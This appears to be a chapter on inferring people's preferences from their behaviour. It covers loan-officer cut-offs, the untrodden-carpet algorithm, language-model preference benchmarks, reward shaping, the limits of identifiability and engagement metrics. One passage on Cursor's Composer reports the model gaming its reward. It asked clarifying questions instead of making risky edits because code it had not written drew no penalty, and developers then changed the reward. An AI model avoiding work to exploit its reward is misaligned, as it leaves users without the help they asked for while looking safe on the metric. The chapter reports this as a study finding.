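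With 21 real participants the advantage was much less clear. The errors were 1.01, 0.91 and 0.85 in the same order, and the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The researchers also estimated how often a robot acting on the inferred preferences would go against the person's wishes. It would do so in 33 per cent of its actions with preferences inferred from actions alone, 36 per cent with the combination and 47 per cent with buttons alone. The participants had picked their preferences from a list beforehand, which gave the researchers a correct answer to compare with but made the task easier than learning what someone wants in their own kitchen.

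### What a lender's cut-off reveals

For yes-or-no decisions, a simpler method called inverse decision theory can reveal how serious someone considers each kind of mistake. Laidlaw and Russell analyse it in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*. The method has the same goal as the comparisons of whole systems in the previous section, but it uses decisions that people have already made.

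Count repayment as the positive outcome again, so that a false positive is a bad loan and a false negative is a missed good one. Only the ratio of the two costs affects decisions, so we can scale them to add up to 1. A bad loan then costs c and a missed good one costs 1 − c. If an applicant will repay with probability q, the expected cost of approval is c × (1 − q) and the expected cost of refusal is (1 − c) × q. Approval is the better choice when

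c × (1 − q) ≤ (1 − c) × q, which simplifies to q ≥ c

The lender's cut-off therefore equals the cost of a bad loan. A lender who approves applicants whose repayment probability is at least 0.8 treats a bad loan as four times as costly as a missed good one (0.8 against 0.2).

An observer can find the cut-off by sorting past decisions by repayment probability. If an officer refused applicants at 0.62, 0.74 and 0.79 and approved others at 0.83 and 0.91, her cut-off lies between 0.79 and 0.83. That range implies that she treats a bad loan as between 3.8 and 4.9 times as costly as a missed good one, even if she has never thought about the ratio.

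Only decisions about applicants near the cut-off make the estimate of a lender's preferences precise. If every applicant were certain either to repay or to default, any sensible lender would approve those who would repay and refuse the rest, whether it strongly or only slightly disliked bad loans. No number of these decisions would reveal how much it disliked them. Laidlaw and Russell prove this, using the example of a traveller who may carry a dangerous disease. Nobody would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test, but a decision about a traveller with some symptoms and no test shows how the decision maker weighs public health against personal freedom.

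This result is surprising because uncertainty usually makes inference harder. Earlier researchers had expected preferences to be harder to learn from people who could not see everything relevant.

### How many decisions an observer needs

To estimate c to within ε (epsilon), with a probability of at most δ (delta) of missing that target, it is enough to observe m decisions, where

m ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ (p × ε)

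The number p measures how densely the cases cluster around the cut-off. More precisely, a case must have a probability of at least p × ε of falling within a distance ε below the cut-off, and at least that probability of falling within the same distance above it.

The estimate is close enough once the observer has seen one case in each of these two narrow bands. The chance that all m cases miss a particular band is at most exp(−m × p × ε), so the chance of missing at least one of the two bands is at most twice that. Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the bound.

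If repayment probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, p is 1, and an observer needs 185 decisions to estimate the cut-off c to within 0.02 with 95 per cent confidence. For a cut-off of 0.8, that precision narrows the cost ratio to between about 3.5 and 4.6. If cases near the cut-off are a tenth as common, the observer needs 1,845 decisions. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can do better by more than a constant factor.

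Asking questions is more efficient than observing decisions. Metric elicitation needs only a few more questions to halve the remaining range, while an observer needs twice as many decisions to halve the error. But a bank may have thousands of past decisions on file, and its officers made them about real applicants rather than a chart of error rates.

### When the officer makes mistakes

The calculation so far assumes that the officer makes the best use of the facts. Laidlaw and Russell relax this assumption to cover an officer who considers only a limited set of decision rules. For instance, she may read the applicant's income and debts but ignore years of rent payments.

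An observer who knows this can still recover her cut-off. Her decisions look erratic when judged on the full file, because she refuses one applicant with a 0.88 chance of repaying and approves another with a 0.75 chance. Using only income and debts, the observer recalculates these probabilities as 0.78 and 0.83, so a single cut-off between them explains both decisions. The same bound on the number of decisions applies, with p measured on the new probabilities. The main technical condition is that raising the cost of a bad loan may turn some approvals into refusals but never the reverse.

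Often the observer does not know which facts the officer ignores and must learn that too. The number of decisions needed can then grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so halving the error may take four times as many. If the officer uses only a few facts, the number grows with the logarithm of the file's length. The proof also requires the possible rules to meet a smoothness condition. Without it, in some cases no amount of data reveals the cut-off.

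These results depend on knowing what kind of mistake the officer makes. If the observer assumes only that her decisions are nearly optimal, even unlimited data will not determine c. The difficulty of separating what people want from their mistakes extends well beyond this example.

A lender would also have trouble supplying the repayment probabilities, which the theorems take as known. Refused applicants have no repayment record, so the lender has to guess at the cases just below the cut-off, which are half of what the method needs. The officer may know things that are not in the file, such as how an applicant explained a missed payment. The method also assumes that she minimises expected cost, although people often depart from that rule when they face risks. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that this and several related methods assume that people's way of deciding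 stays fixed, which seems doubtful for an officer in her first year.

### Testing for a double standard

An observer can use the same calculation to check whether an officer holds different groups to different standards, by estimating a separate cut-off for each group from the officer's decisions. If she approves men whose probability of repaying is at least 0.8 but requires 0.9 for women, she treats a bad loan to a man as four times as costly as a missed good one, and a bad loan to a woman as nine times as costly.

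Laidlaw and Russell connect this test to calibration. A single calibrated score with a single threshold could have produced all her decisions if the cut-offs are equal, but not if they differ and some applicants fall between them.

Comparing default rates among approved applicants can give the wrong answer. An officer might require everyone to have at least a 0.8 chance of repaying, but most approved applicants in one group have a 0.95 chance while most in the other have 0.82. About 5 per cent of the first group's loans will fail and 18 per cent of the second's, which could look like favouritism towards the second group. The test avoids this problem because it is based on the cut-off itself.

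The result still depends on what counts as a good loan. In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues studied a lender that assigned applicants to loan examiners more or less at random, which let them estimate how profitable borderline applicants were. They found significant bias against immigrants and older applicants when they measured long-run profit, the outcome the firm cared about, but none when they used the short-run measure on which the firm judged its examiners. The examiners' decisions therefore reflected their incentives, and a system that treated those decisions as the firm's preferences would learn to repeat the bias.

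### What an untrodden carpet shows

People also leave evidence of their preferences in places where nobody recorded their choices. Suppose a robot has to cross a room by either a paved path or a carpet. Even if it has never seen anyone cross the room, it can infer from a spotless carpet that the people who live there have probably avoided walking on it, and that it should do the same.

The noisy-choice formula shows how strong this evidence can be. Suppose the two ways across the room are equally quick and people have crossed 20 times. If they didn't care about the carpet, each crossing would have a 50 per cent chance of marking it, and the chance of a clean carpet after all 20 would be about one in a million. If keeping off the carpet were worth 4 to them, with β at 1, each crossing would have a 1.8 per cent chance of marking it, and the chance of a clean carpet would be 70 per cent. After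 a single crossing, a clean carpet would be only about twice as likely under the second assumption as under the first.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this idea into an algorithm. In their main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. The robot sees the room as Alice left it and assumes that she had been acting in it for a certain number of steps. The algorithm then works as follows:

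1. Describe each state of the room by a few features, such as the number of broken vases, and give each feature a weight. The weights make up Alice's possible reward function.
2. Use the noisy-choice formula to calculate how probable each possible history of the room would be if Alice had those weights.
3. Add up the probabilities of all the histories that end with the room as it is now.
4. Adjust the weights to increase that total, and repeat.

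*Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) explains the result in terms of effort. Keeping a vase intact takes some care, so an intact vase suggests that Alice values it. Dust on the vase doesn't suggest that she likes dust, because it gathers without any effort from her.

The robot adds the inferred reward to the one Alice specified and plans to maximize the sum. The researchers compared this approach with three others in small simulated rooms. One robot followed only the specified reward, a second also avoided changing any of the room's features, and a third avoided changes that would make other states of the room unreachable.

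| Test | Specified reward only | Avoids any change | Avoids irreversible change | Learns from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't break a vase on the way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Don't break a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Pick apples without being told to | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Use up a battery to keep the train running, without being told to | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
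| Don't break a vase that was far from Alice's path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The second robot broke the train to keep it in the same place. In the battery test, the two cautious robots counted battery use as damage, while the robot that learned from the state of the room detected that one battery was already gone and the train was still running.

The last row shows the main weakness of the method. Alice would never have gone near the distant vase, so the robot can't tell from the unbroken vase whether she cares about it. The robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered starting points from which her shortest path would have crossed the vase, and inferred that she had avoided it.

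A lender's archive has similar evidence and gaps. If officers always sent refusals in sealed envelopes even though postcards were cheaper, a system told only to cut postage could infer that it should not switch to postcards. But the archive can't show whether applicants would object to a lender using data on when they shop if the officers never had that data.

Shah and colleagues list other limits. The algorithm requires an exact model of how the world works, features chosen by hand, and the length of time Alice had been acting. It learns little if the assumed time is too short. If the time is too long, it still learns what to avoid but misjudges what she wants done, since two apples picked in a hundred steps, for example, suggest that she hardly wanted apples.

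The method also favours the status quo. If Alice's room is a mess, the inferred reward will not encourage tidying, even if she has just asked for it. The researchers handled such conflicts by tuning how much weight her request gets, but they suggest that it might be better for the robot to ask her. Some preferences, such as wanting oxygen in the air, never show up as effort because people did not have to act to satisfy them.

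The tests used tiny worlds in which a program played Alice. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), Lindner, Shah and colleagues extended the idea to simulated robots with continuous movement, using neural networks to learn the features and to work backwards from the present state. Their algorithm could reproduce a particular skill from a single snapshot of a robot performing it. However, the robot in the snapshot was acting optimally, and people rarely do so when they arrange rooms or decide on loans.

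### Inferring household habits from three demonstrations

Language models make some of this easier because they already encode a lot about what people usually want. *Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these models can also learn what a particular person wants. Its benchmark covers 290 household preferences, such as washing fruit before cutting it or keeping eggs in the fridge. A model receives three demonstrations with no explanation, then a vague instruction in a new scene, such as "prepare an apple", and has to name the preference that applies.

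The main tests covered preferences about how to handle or store things and about the order of tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked from written logs of the demonstrations, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked from video. Newer models have since overtaken both. The table shows how often each model named the right preference.

| Model and evidence | Handling and storage | Order of tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
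| GPT-5.5, with demonstrations | 92% | 78% | 85% |
| GPT-5.5, without demonstrations | 82% | 19% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with demonstrations | 63% | 52% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, without demonstrations | 32% | 14% | 23% |

GPT-5.5 could guess most storage preferences without any evidence about the person, so its 92 per cent result is weaker evidence of learning from behaviour than it seems. The demonstrations helped far more with the order of tasks, which is hard to guess from common sense. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap between the two models to the difficulty of learning from video. They may be right, but they did not report GPT-5.5's results on video, so some of the gap could come from the models themselves.

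Models also made better plans when they first wrote down the preference they had inferred. The researchers counted the steps they had to add, remove or replace to turn a model's plan into the correct one. For the order of tasks, GPT-5.5's plans needed 21.9 changes when it planned directly from the demonstrations, 12.5 when it stated the preference first, and 9.8 when it was given the true preference. The researchers conclude that models fail mostly at inferring preferences, not at planning. This is clearly true for handling and storage, where the error almost disappears once the model is given the preference, but for the order of tasks, nearly half of the original error remains.

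The benchmark uses no data from real people. The researchers wrote down each preference and then simulated demonstrations that followed it, so every preference has a short description. Success on it shows that a model can recover an unstated preference, but not that it could recover a tacit one.

### Traces in everyday use

Chatbots and coding assistants collect traces from real users on a huge scale. Someone who copies an answer probably found it useful, but someone who doesn't copy it may have liked it too. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes a copy as the result of two events, the user liking the answer and the user acting on it. If 60 per cent of users like an answer and a third of those copy it, the system records copies from 20 per cent. Half of the remaining 80 per cent also liked the answer. A reward model trained to treat every missing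 copy as dislike would learn to favour the kinds of answers that people copy, such as code, over those they only read.

Users' next messages often show their preferences more clearly. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) extracted 186,000 pieces of feedback from ordinary chatbot conversations and trained a reward model on them, without asking anyone to compare two answers. The model performed as well as or better than conventional reward models, and it improved as the feedback came from more users.

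Some companies already train products this way. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the coding tool Cursor turns users' responses into rewards for its model, Composer, and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In a controlled comparison, the share of the model's edits that users kept rose by 2.28 per cent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. These measures are close to the signals the model trained on, so they are stronger evidence that the training worked than that users got better software. At one point, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed the drop in edits and changed the reward.

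## Whether behaviour is enough to determine preferences

Methods that learn preferences from choices assume a particular relationship between what people prefer and what they do. Under that assumption, observing more decisions usually makes the estimate more precise. But if two different preferences would lead a person to make exactly the same decisions, observing more of them can't show which preference the person has. A preference is identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would be enough to single it out as the true one.

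Some failures of identifiability are harmless. Under the noisy-choice formula, an observer can't determine the zero point or the scale of a person's values, but a system choosing on that person's behalf would pick the same option regardless. Ambiguity does more damage when rewards differ in ways that show up only after circumstances change, or when an observer can't separate what a person wants from the mistakes they make.

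### When the same behaviour fits different rewards

Suppose a person receives a bonus on arriving in a situation and has to pay it back on leaving. The bonus can't affect their choices, because it cancels out whatever they do. Researchers call the addition of such bonuses to a reward function shaping. If Φ (phi) is the size of the bonus in each situation and k is the discount factor, the shaped reward is

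r(situation, action) + k × (average Φ of the next situation) − Φ(current situation)

Over a whole sequence of actions, the Φ terms cancel except the one from the starting situation, which is the same for every course of action.

The table shows two reward functions, with k set to 1, that would both lead the officer to phone applicants' employers.

| | She wants a verified file | She likes phoning |
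|---|---|---|
| Phone the employer | −1 | 2 |
| Don't phone | 0 | 1 |
| Decide on a verified file | 3 | 0 |
| Decide on an unverified file | 1 | 0 |
| **Total if she phones** | 2 | 2 |
| **Total if she doesn't** | 1 | 1 |

The second column is a shaped version of the first, with Φ equal to 3 for a verified file, 1 for an unverified file, and 0 at the start and end. In both columns she gains 1 by phoning, so when β is 1 the noisy-choice formula predicts that she will phone 73 per cent of the time.

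Now suppose the lender gets access to payroll records, which verify every file automatically. If the officer wants verified files, she gets a reward of 3 without the call and 2 with it. If she likes phoning, she still prefers to call, for a reward of 2 rather than 1. A system that had learned the second reward function would keep phoning employers for information it already had.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, explains that under the noisy-choice model, two reward functions that lead to the same behaviour in a known environment, with a known discount factor, can differ only by shaping. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that shaping also preserves the ranking of all possible ways of behaving. A system can therefore safely maximise a shaped reward as long as its actions keep having the same consequences.

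### Carrying a reward into a new environment

One remedy is to assume the value of one action in each situation. In a study of serialised fiction that Rawat and Rust describe, the researchers assumed that leaving a story was worth zero to a reader. Kang calls this kind of assumption a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent, whereas Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both descriptions are fair, because the model can fit past behaviour perfectly with any such assumption, but a wrong one can make its predictions for a new environment inaccurate. If an observer assumed that deciding on a file was worth nothing to the loan officer, whether or not she had verified it, the observer would have to conclude that she makes her calls because she likes phoning.

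An observer can also watch the person in more than one environment. A few weeks of records after the payroll change would show which column of the table describes the officer. Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that two environments are enough to recover a reward function up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. Expert demonstrations are expensive, so *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents algorithms that choose which environments to collect them in.

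A third approach restricts the form of the reward. Justin Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot and then disabled two of its legs. The robot failed completely with a reward that had absorbed details of how its original body moved, but it learned to crawl with a method designed to separate those details from the reward. However, Kang shows that the guarantee behind this method requires, among other things, that the reward depend only on the situation and that the result of every action be certain. Lending doesn't meet the second condition, since nobody knows for certain whether a borrower will repay.

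More data from the same environment cannot replace these assumptions. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study reward functions that are weighted sums of known features. They prove that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so quadrupling the demonstrations halves the error. This holds even if no reward function of this form explains the behaviour, but the estimate then approaches the best-fitting weights, which need not reflect what the person wants.

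Some assumptions have passed tests. Rawat and Rust cite two studies in which a model fitted to a field experiment's control group accurately predicted how the treatment group would behave.

Even an observer who knows a person's reward may be unable to predict what they will do next, because people also act on beliefs that the observer can't see. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, make this point about AI systems. In their example, a system chooses between two treatments, and an observer knows its goal and how well each treatment works for its current patients. Two different models of how blood pressure affects the disease fit everything the observer has seen. For new patients whose blood pressure is held fixed by another drug, the treatments' success rates are 20 and 80 per cent under one model, and 80 and 40 per cent under the other.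 The observer can't tell which model the system uses, and so can't predict its choice. Bellot and colleagues also show that an observer can't determine from behaviour alone whether a system's decisions are fair according to its own model of the world.

### Does the officer dislike risk or misjudge it?

Unknown beliefs also make preferences hard to infer in ordinary lending. With the $500 gain and $4,500 loss used earlier, a loan is profitable on average when the chance of repayment is above 0.9. An officer who refuses every applicant whose chance is below 0.95 may judge the risks correctly but mind losing a dollar about 2.1 times as much as she enjoys gaining one. Or she may care only about profit but think every applicant is twice as likely to default as they really are, so she sees a 5 per cent risk as 10 per cent.

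Both explanations predict the same decision for every applicant, but software that acts for her should treat them differently. If she dislikes risk, the software should keep the cut-off at 0.95, but if she misjudges it, the software should use accurate probabilities and approve the applicants between 0.90 and 0.95. Basic inverse decision theory would conclude that she dislikes risk, because it assumes that she makes the best use of the facts.

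### Why any preference fits any behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) generalises this problem. It describes a person as a pair: a reward function R and a planner p, the process that turns R into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. It outputs a policy, which specifies what a person would do in every situation. A pair fits the person if p(R) = π, where π is the person's actual policy.

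They assume the best case for the observer, who already knows the person's whole policy. Watching the person for longer would then add nothing, and the only task left is to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

Their first result is that every reward function fits every policy. They prove it by pairing an arbitrary reward function with a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the policy π. The officer might want profit, want to ruin the bank, or care only about the colour of the application form, and for each of these motives there is a planner that produces exactly the decisions she makes.

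Hedging doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a system must approve or refuse one application, and the right decision is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. Regret is how much worse the system does than the best it could have done, so a wrong decision has a regret of 2. If the system has no idea which decision is right, it can limit its expected regret to 1 by tossing a coin, but no policy can guarantee less. Armstrong and Mindermann use a general version of this result, by Everitt and colleagues: whatever a system does, some reward function would give it at least half of the largest possible regret. In their introduction, Armstrong and Mindermann call the potential regret "near-maximal", which is stronger than the bound they cite.

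### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Scientists face a similar problem when many theories fit the same data, and they usually favour the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether this rule, Occam's razor, would work here. They measure a pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They find that three absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits.

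| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about the officer |
|---|---|---|
| Produces her actual decisions whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and just happens to act this way |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does and never makes a mistake |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and always picks the worst option |

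In any pair that fits, applying the planner to the reward function reproduces her policy. The pair must therefore contain enough information to specify the policy, so it cannot be much simpler than the policy. Each pair in the table consists of the policy and a few extra lines of code, so it is close to the minimum possible complexity.

Suppose a pair is sensible, in that R is what the officer really wants and p accurately describes how she decides. A second pair can reverse the sign of R and use a planner that reverses it again before doing what p does. The two reversals cancel, so both pairs produce the same decisions. The second pair is only slightly longer than the first, but it implies that the officer wants the opposite of what she really wants and is systematically bad at getting it.

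Finally, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible pair is probably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify exactly how biased a person is in each situation. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy includes what people paid, but not how much of each price was a mistake.

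They also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length makes little difference. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would rule out the three pairs in the table, but not a combination that uses one of those pairs in some situations and another in the rest. It also wouldn't rule out the pair with reversed signs.

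### How much the argument proves

The proof that any reward fits any behaviour is short, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it trivial. The argument about simplicity is more surprising but has weaknesses. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could make the sensible pair the shortest of all. The argument therefore covers only "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, and there is no agreed definition of such languages. The claim that sensible pairs are more complex is also a conjecture. But the main conclusion doesn't depend on that claim, because a rule that can't distinguish the officer's wishes from their exact opposite is no use for learning what she wants.

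A more practical objection is that nobody would find these planners plausible, and Armstrong and Mindermann would agree. People judge one another's wishes and mistakes every day, and their judgements often match. They can't do this from behaviour alone, so they must share assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. The argument shows that an observer needs some of these assumptions, but not that they are hard to find.

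Asking the officer what she wants doesn't remove the need for assumptions, because her answer is also behaviour. Examining how her brain reaches a decision might help. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who stays in a hand of poker against Bob. She may want his money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. Her reasoning differs between the two cases even though she acts the same way, but an observer would have to know what each step in her brain represents to use that difference.

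### Modelling particular mistakes

In practice, researchers can build specific biases into the planner. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, do this for false beliefs and temptation. They model temptation as hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + d. Under this rule, $100 today is worth more than $110 tomorrow, which is discounted to $55. But $110 in 31 days is worth more than $100 in 30 days (about $3.44 against $3.23), so a person who plans to wait for the $110 changes their mind on the thirtieth day and takes the $100.

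In the main example, a person sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and eats there instead. A naive planner makes this mistake because they don't foresee the temptation, while a sophisticated planner foresees it and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. The algorithm takes many combinations of preferences, beliefs and strength of temptation, and calculates how probable each is given the person's route.

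In one test, the person ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the longer route. A model that did not account for temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the trip to the café as noise. The new model gave a 59 per cent probability that the person preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 per cent chose the café. That is too close to an even split to show that most people would agree, but it suggests that the participants were not simply counting visits.

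Two other experiments support the comparison with human judgement. When 120 participants knew that the person had chosen the café before, they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of the new route. Other participants, who did not know this, wrote their own explanations and mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and the model also ranked those explanations higher.

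Evans and colleagues' algorithm considers only a small family of planners that they chose in advance, so their work doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann. The algorithm can't infer that the person hates both restaurants and is bad at avoiding them, because no planner in the family works that way. Evans and colleagues also measure success by agreement with people's judgements, and say that the field needs alternatives to this standard. An algorithm that matches those judgements has captured some of the assumptions people share, but people could all be wrong about the person on the way to the café.

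### When the model of behaviour is slightly wrong

Any list of biases will be incomplete, so it matters how much harm a small error in the planner can do. Suppose a borrower would pay at most a one-off fee of $1,000 to avoid a monthly phone call from her lender for the rest of her life. Avoiding each call is worth about $10 to her if she discounts the future by 1 per cent a month, and about $20 if she discounts it by 2 per cent. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.98 when the true one is 0.99 will therefore estimate that she dislikes the calls about twice as much as she does.

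*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out in general which errors in the model of behaviour keep the inferred reward function within a chosen distance of the true one. Measuring that distance by comparing the rewards numerically can mislead. A reward of 0.001 for each approval is numerically close to −0.001, but a system maximising the first would approve everyone and a system maximising the second would refuse everyone. Skalse and Abate instead use a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0 only when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

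Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild errors in a model of human behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward, both for the noisy-choice model and for the other models in common use. This doesn't show how often real estimates go badly wrong, but they also argue that no realistic model will ever be completely free from error. A good fit to past choices doesn't show that the remaining error is harmless.

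### Facts and value judgements

Some assumptions about planners are factual and can be tested against evidence. A lender can ask the officer to write down each applicant's chance of default and compare her estimates with what happens to the loans she approves. If borrowers she rates at 10 per cent risk default only 5 per cent of the time, she probably overestimates risk. This test still assumes that she writes down what she believes, but few people would dispute that without a special reason.

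Temptation is harder to classify, because experiments can show that people reverse their choices as a reward gets closer, but not that the earlier, more patient choice should count as their preference. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit, and suggest that a model could predict this person's behaviour well and still miss what they value. Most people would probably agree, but the judgement that the wish to quit matters more than the daily choice to smoke doesn't come from the data.

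People also disagree about what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, in which participants disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. An observer who relied on people's own views of their mistakes would therefore get different results before and after such an argument.

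The loan officer's case raises both kinds of question. Repayment records can show whether she overestimates the risk of default. If her estimates are accurate, she must mind losses more than she values equal gains, and someone has to decide whether to respect that or correct it. Armstrong and Mindermann list loss aversion among the biases that make people depart from rationality. The officer may see it as prudence, but an applicant with a 93 per cent chance of repaying may think it unfair to be refused because of it.

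## When behaviour, labels and ratings do not show what people want

People who watch, label or rate something are not always expressing the preference that a developer wants to learn. Video platforms usually treat time spent watching as a sign of what people want. Developers of moderation software assume that someone who labels a comment obscene would also say that it breaks a rule against obscenity, and chatbot developers assume that highly rated answers have the qualities that raters care about. Each of these assumptions can fail even before an optimiser has changed anything.

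### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) study viewing time in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, even though the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

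In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The user watches one item after another, and four numbers describe the session:

- v is the value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as it wants more.
- W is the value of what the user would otherwise be doing, which the user gives up for every item.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants another.
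- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, in which case the user goes on to the next one automatically. Kleinberg and his co-authors call this moreishness.

A session has two phases. The first lasts while the reflective self wants more, which is 1 ÷ (1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net benefit of v − W. After that the user gains nothing from watching, but can't leave until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. That takes another p ÷ (1 − p) items on average, and each costs the user W. Adding the two phases gives

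session length = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − p × W ÷ (1 − p)

Suppose q is 0.9, so the user wants ten items on average. Each wanted item is worth 2, and the user's time is worth 1 per item.

| Chance of an automatic next item (p) | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
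| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 19 | 29 | −9 |

The last row applies only to someone who opens the app without foreseeing what will happen. In the model, the reflective self does foresee it, so this user would stay away, and session length and net benefit would both be zero. Sessions are longest when p is 10/11 (about 0.91), where they average 20 items and the user gets no net benefit. If a platform slowly made its videos more moreish, sessions would double in length and then the user would quit.

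The platform in this model tries to make users as well off as possible, but it can observe only how long they stay.

### Why a longer session is ambiguous

Better videos can lengthen sessions too. If p is 0 and the user wants 19 items on average, the average session is again 19 items long, but the net benefit is 19 instead of 1. The platform can't use the average session length to distinguish these two cases.

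Moreishness isn't always harmful, because videos that are hard to stop watching may also be more enjoyable. Suppose the value of each wanted item rises steadily from 2 to 3 as p goes from 0 to 1. As sessions get longer, the net benefit then rises from 10 to a peak of about 14.7, when sessions average 12 items. Beyond that point, longer sessions reduce the net benefit, which reaches zero when they average between 29 and 30 items.

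Sessions can also get longer for reasons unrelated to impulse. Someone who wants to fix a tap may need one short video, but a platform could offer a long series that gets to the point slowly. If the number of wanted items rises from 10 to 15 while the value of each falls from 2 to 1.5, sessions become 50% longer, but the net benefit, after subtracting 1 per item, drops from 10 to 7.5.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that these two mechanisms cover every case in their model. If the content that maximises engagement leaves users worse off than other available content would, either it is more moreish or it holds the reflective self's interest for longer while giving less value per item. They also show that if nothing on the platform is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, the content that keeps people longest is close to the best for them.

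The model treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. Kleinberg and colleagues say that they adopt this perspective. Doing so is a value judgement, as it was for the smoker who wishes to quit. Someone who planned to watch ten videos and watched nineteen may feel that the extra nine were a pleasant waste of time.

### What people say about their feeds

Twitter users could choose between a feed ranked by predicted engagement and one that showed the newest tweets from the accounts they followed, which let researchers compare behaviour with stated preferences. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected the top ten tweets from each feed for 806 users in February 2023. They showed each user the tweets in random order and asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these on Twitter.

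Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-ranked feed. But when asked, users favoured that feed by only 0.06 standard deviations, and for political tweets they favoured the newest-first feed by 0.18. Readers judged the political tweets in the engagement-ranked feed to be much angrier (by 0.75 standard deviations), and those tweets also made them angrier (by 0.37).

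The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. They also had to consider every tweet, when they would normally scroll past many. Still, time on the platform would have been a misleading measure of what these people said they wanted from political content.

In a larger and more recent trial, time spent on X (formerly Twitter) rose while people's reported experience of social media worsened. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. Participants got either the ordinary feeds or one of five alternative rankings, most of which aimed to reduce hostility between political parties. On average, the alternatives increased time on X by 0.32 minutes a day and reduced it by 0.37 minutes on Facebook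 and 0.2 minutes on Reddit. An index of how positively people described their recent experiences on social media fell by 0.038 standard deviations.

Judged only by time on X, the change would have looked like an improvement. The effects are tiny, though, and the averages don't show whether the people who spent longer on X were the ones whose experience got worse. None of the five rankings used people's stated preferences, so the trial doesn't show whether following those preferences would have worked better.

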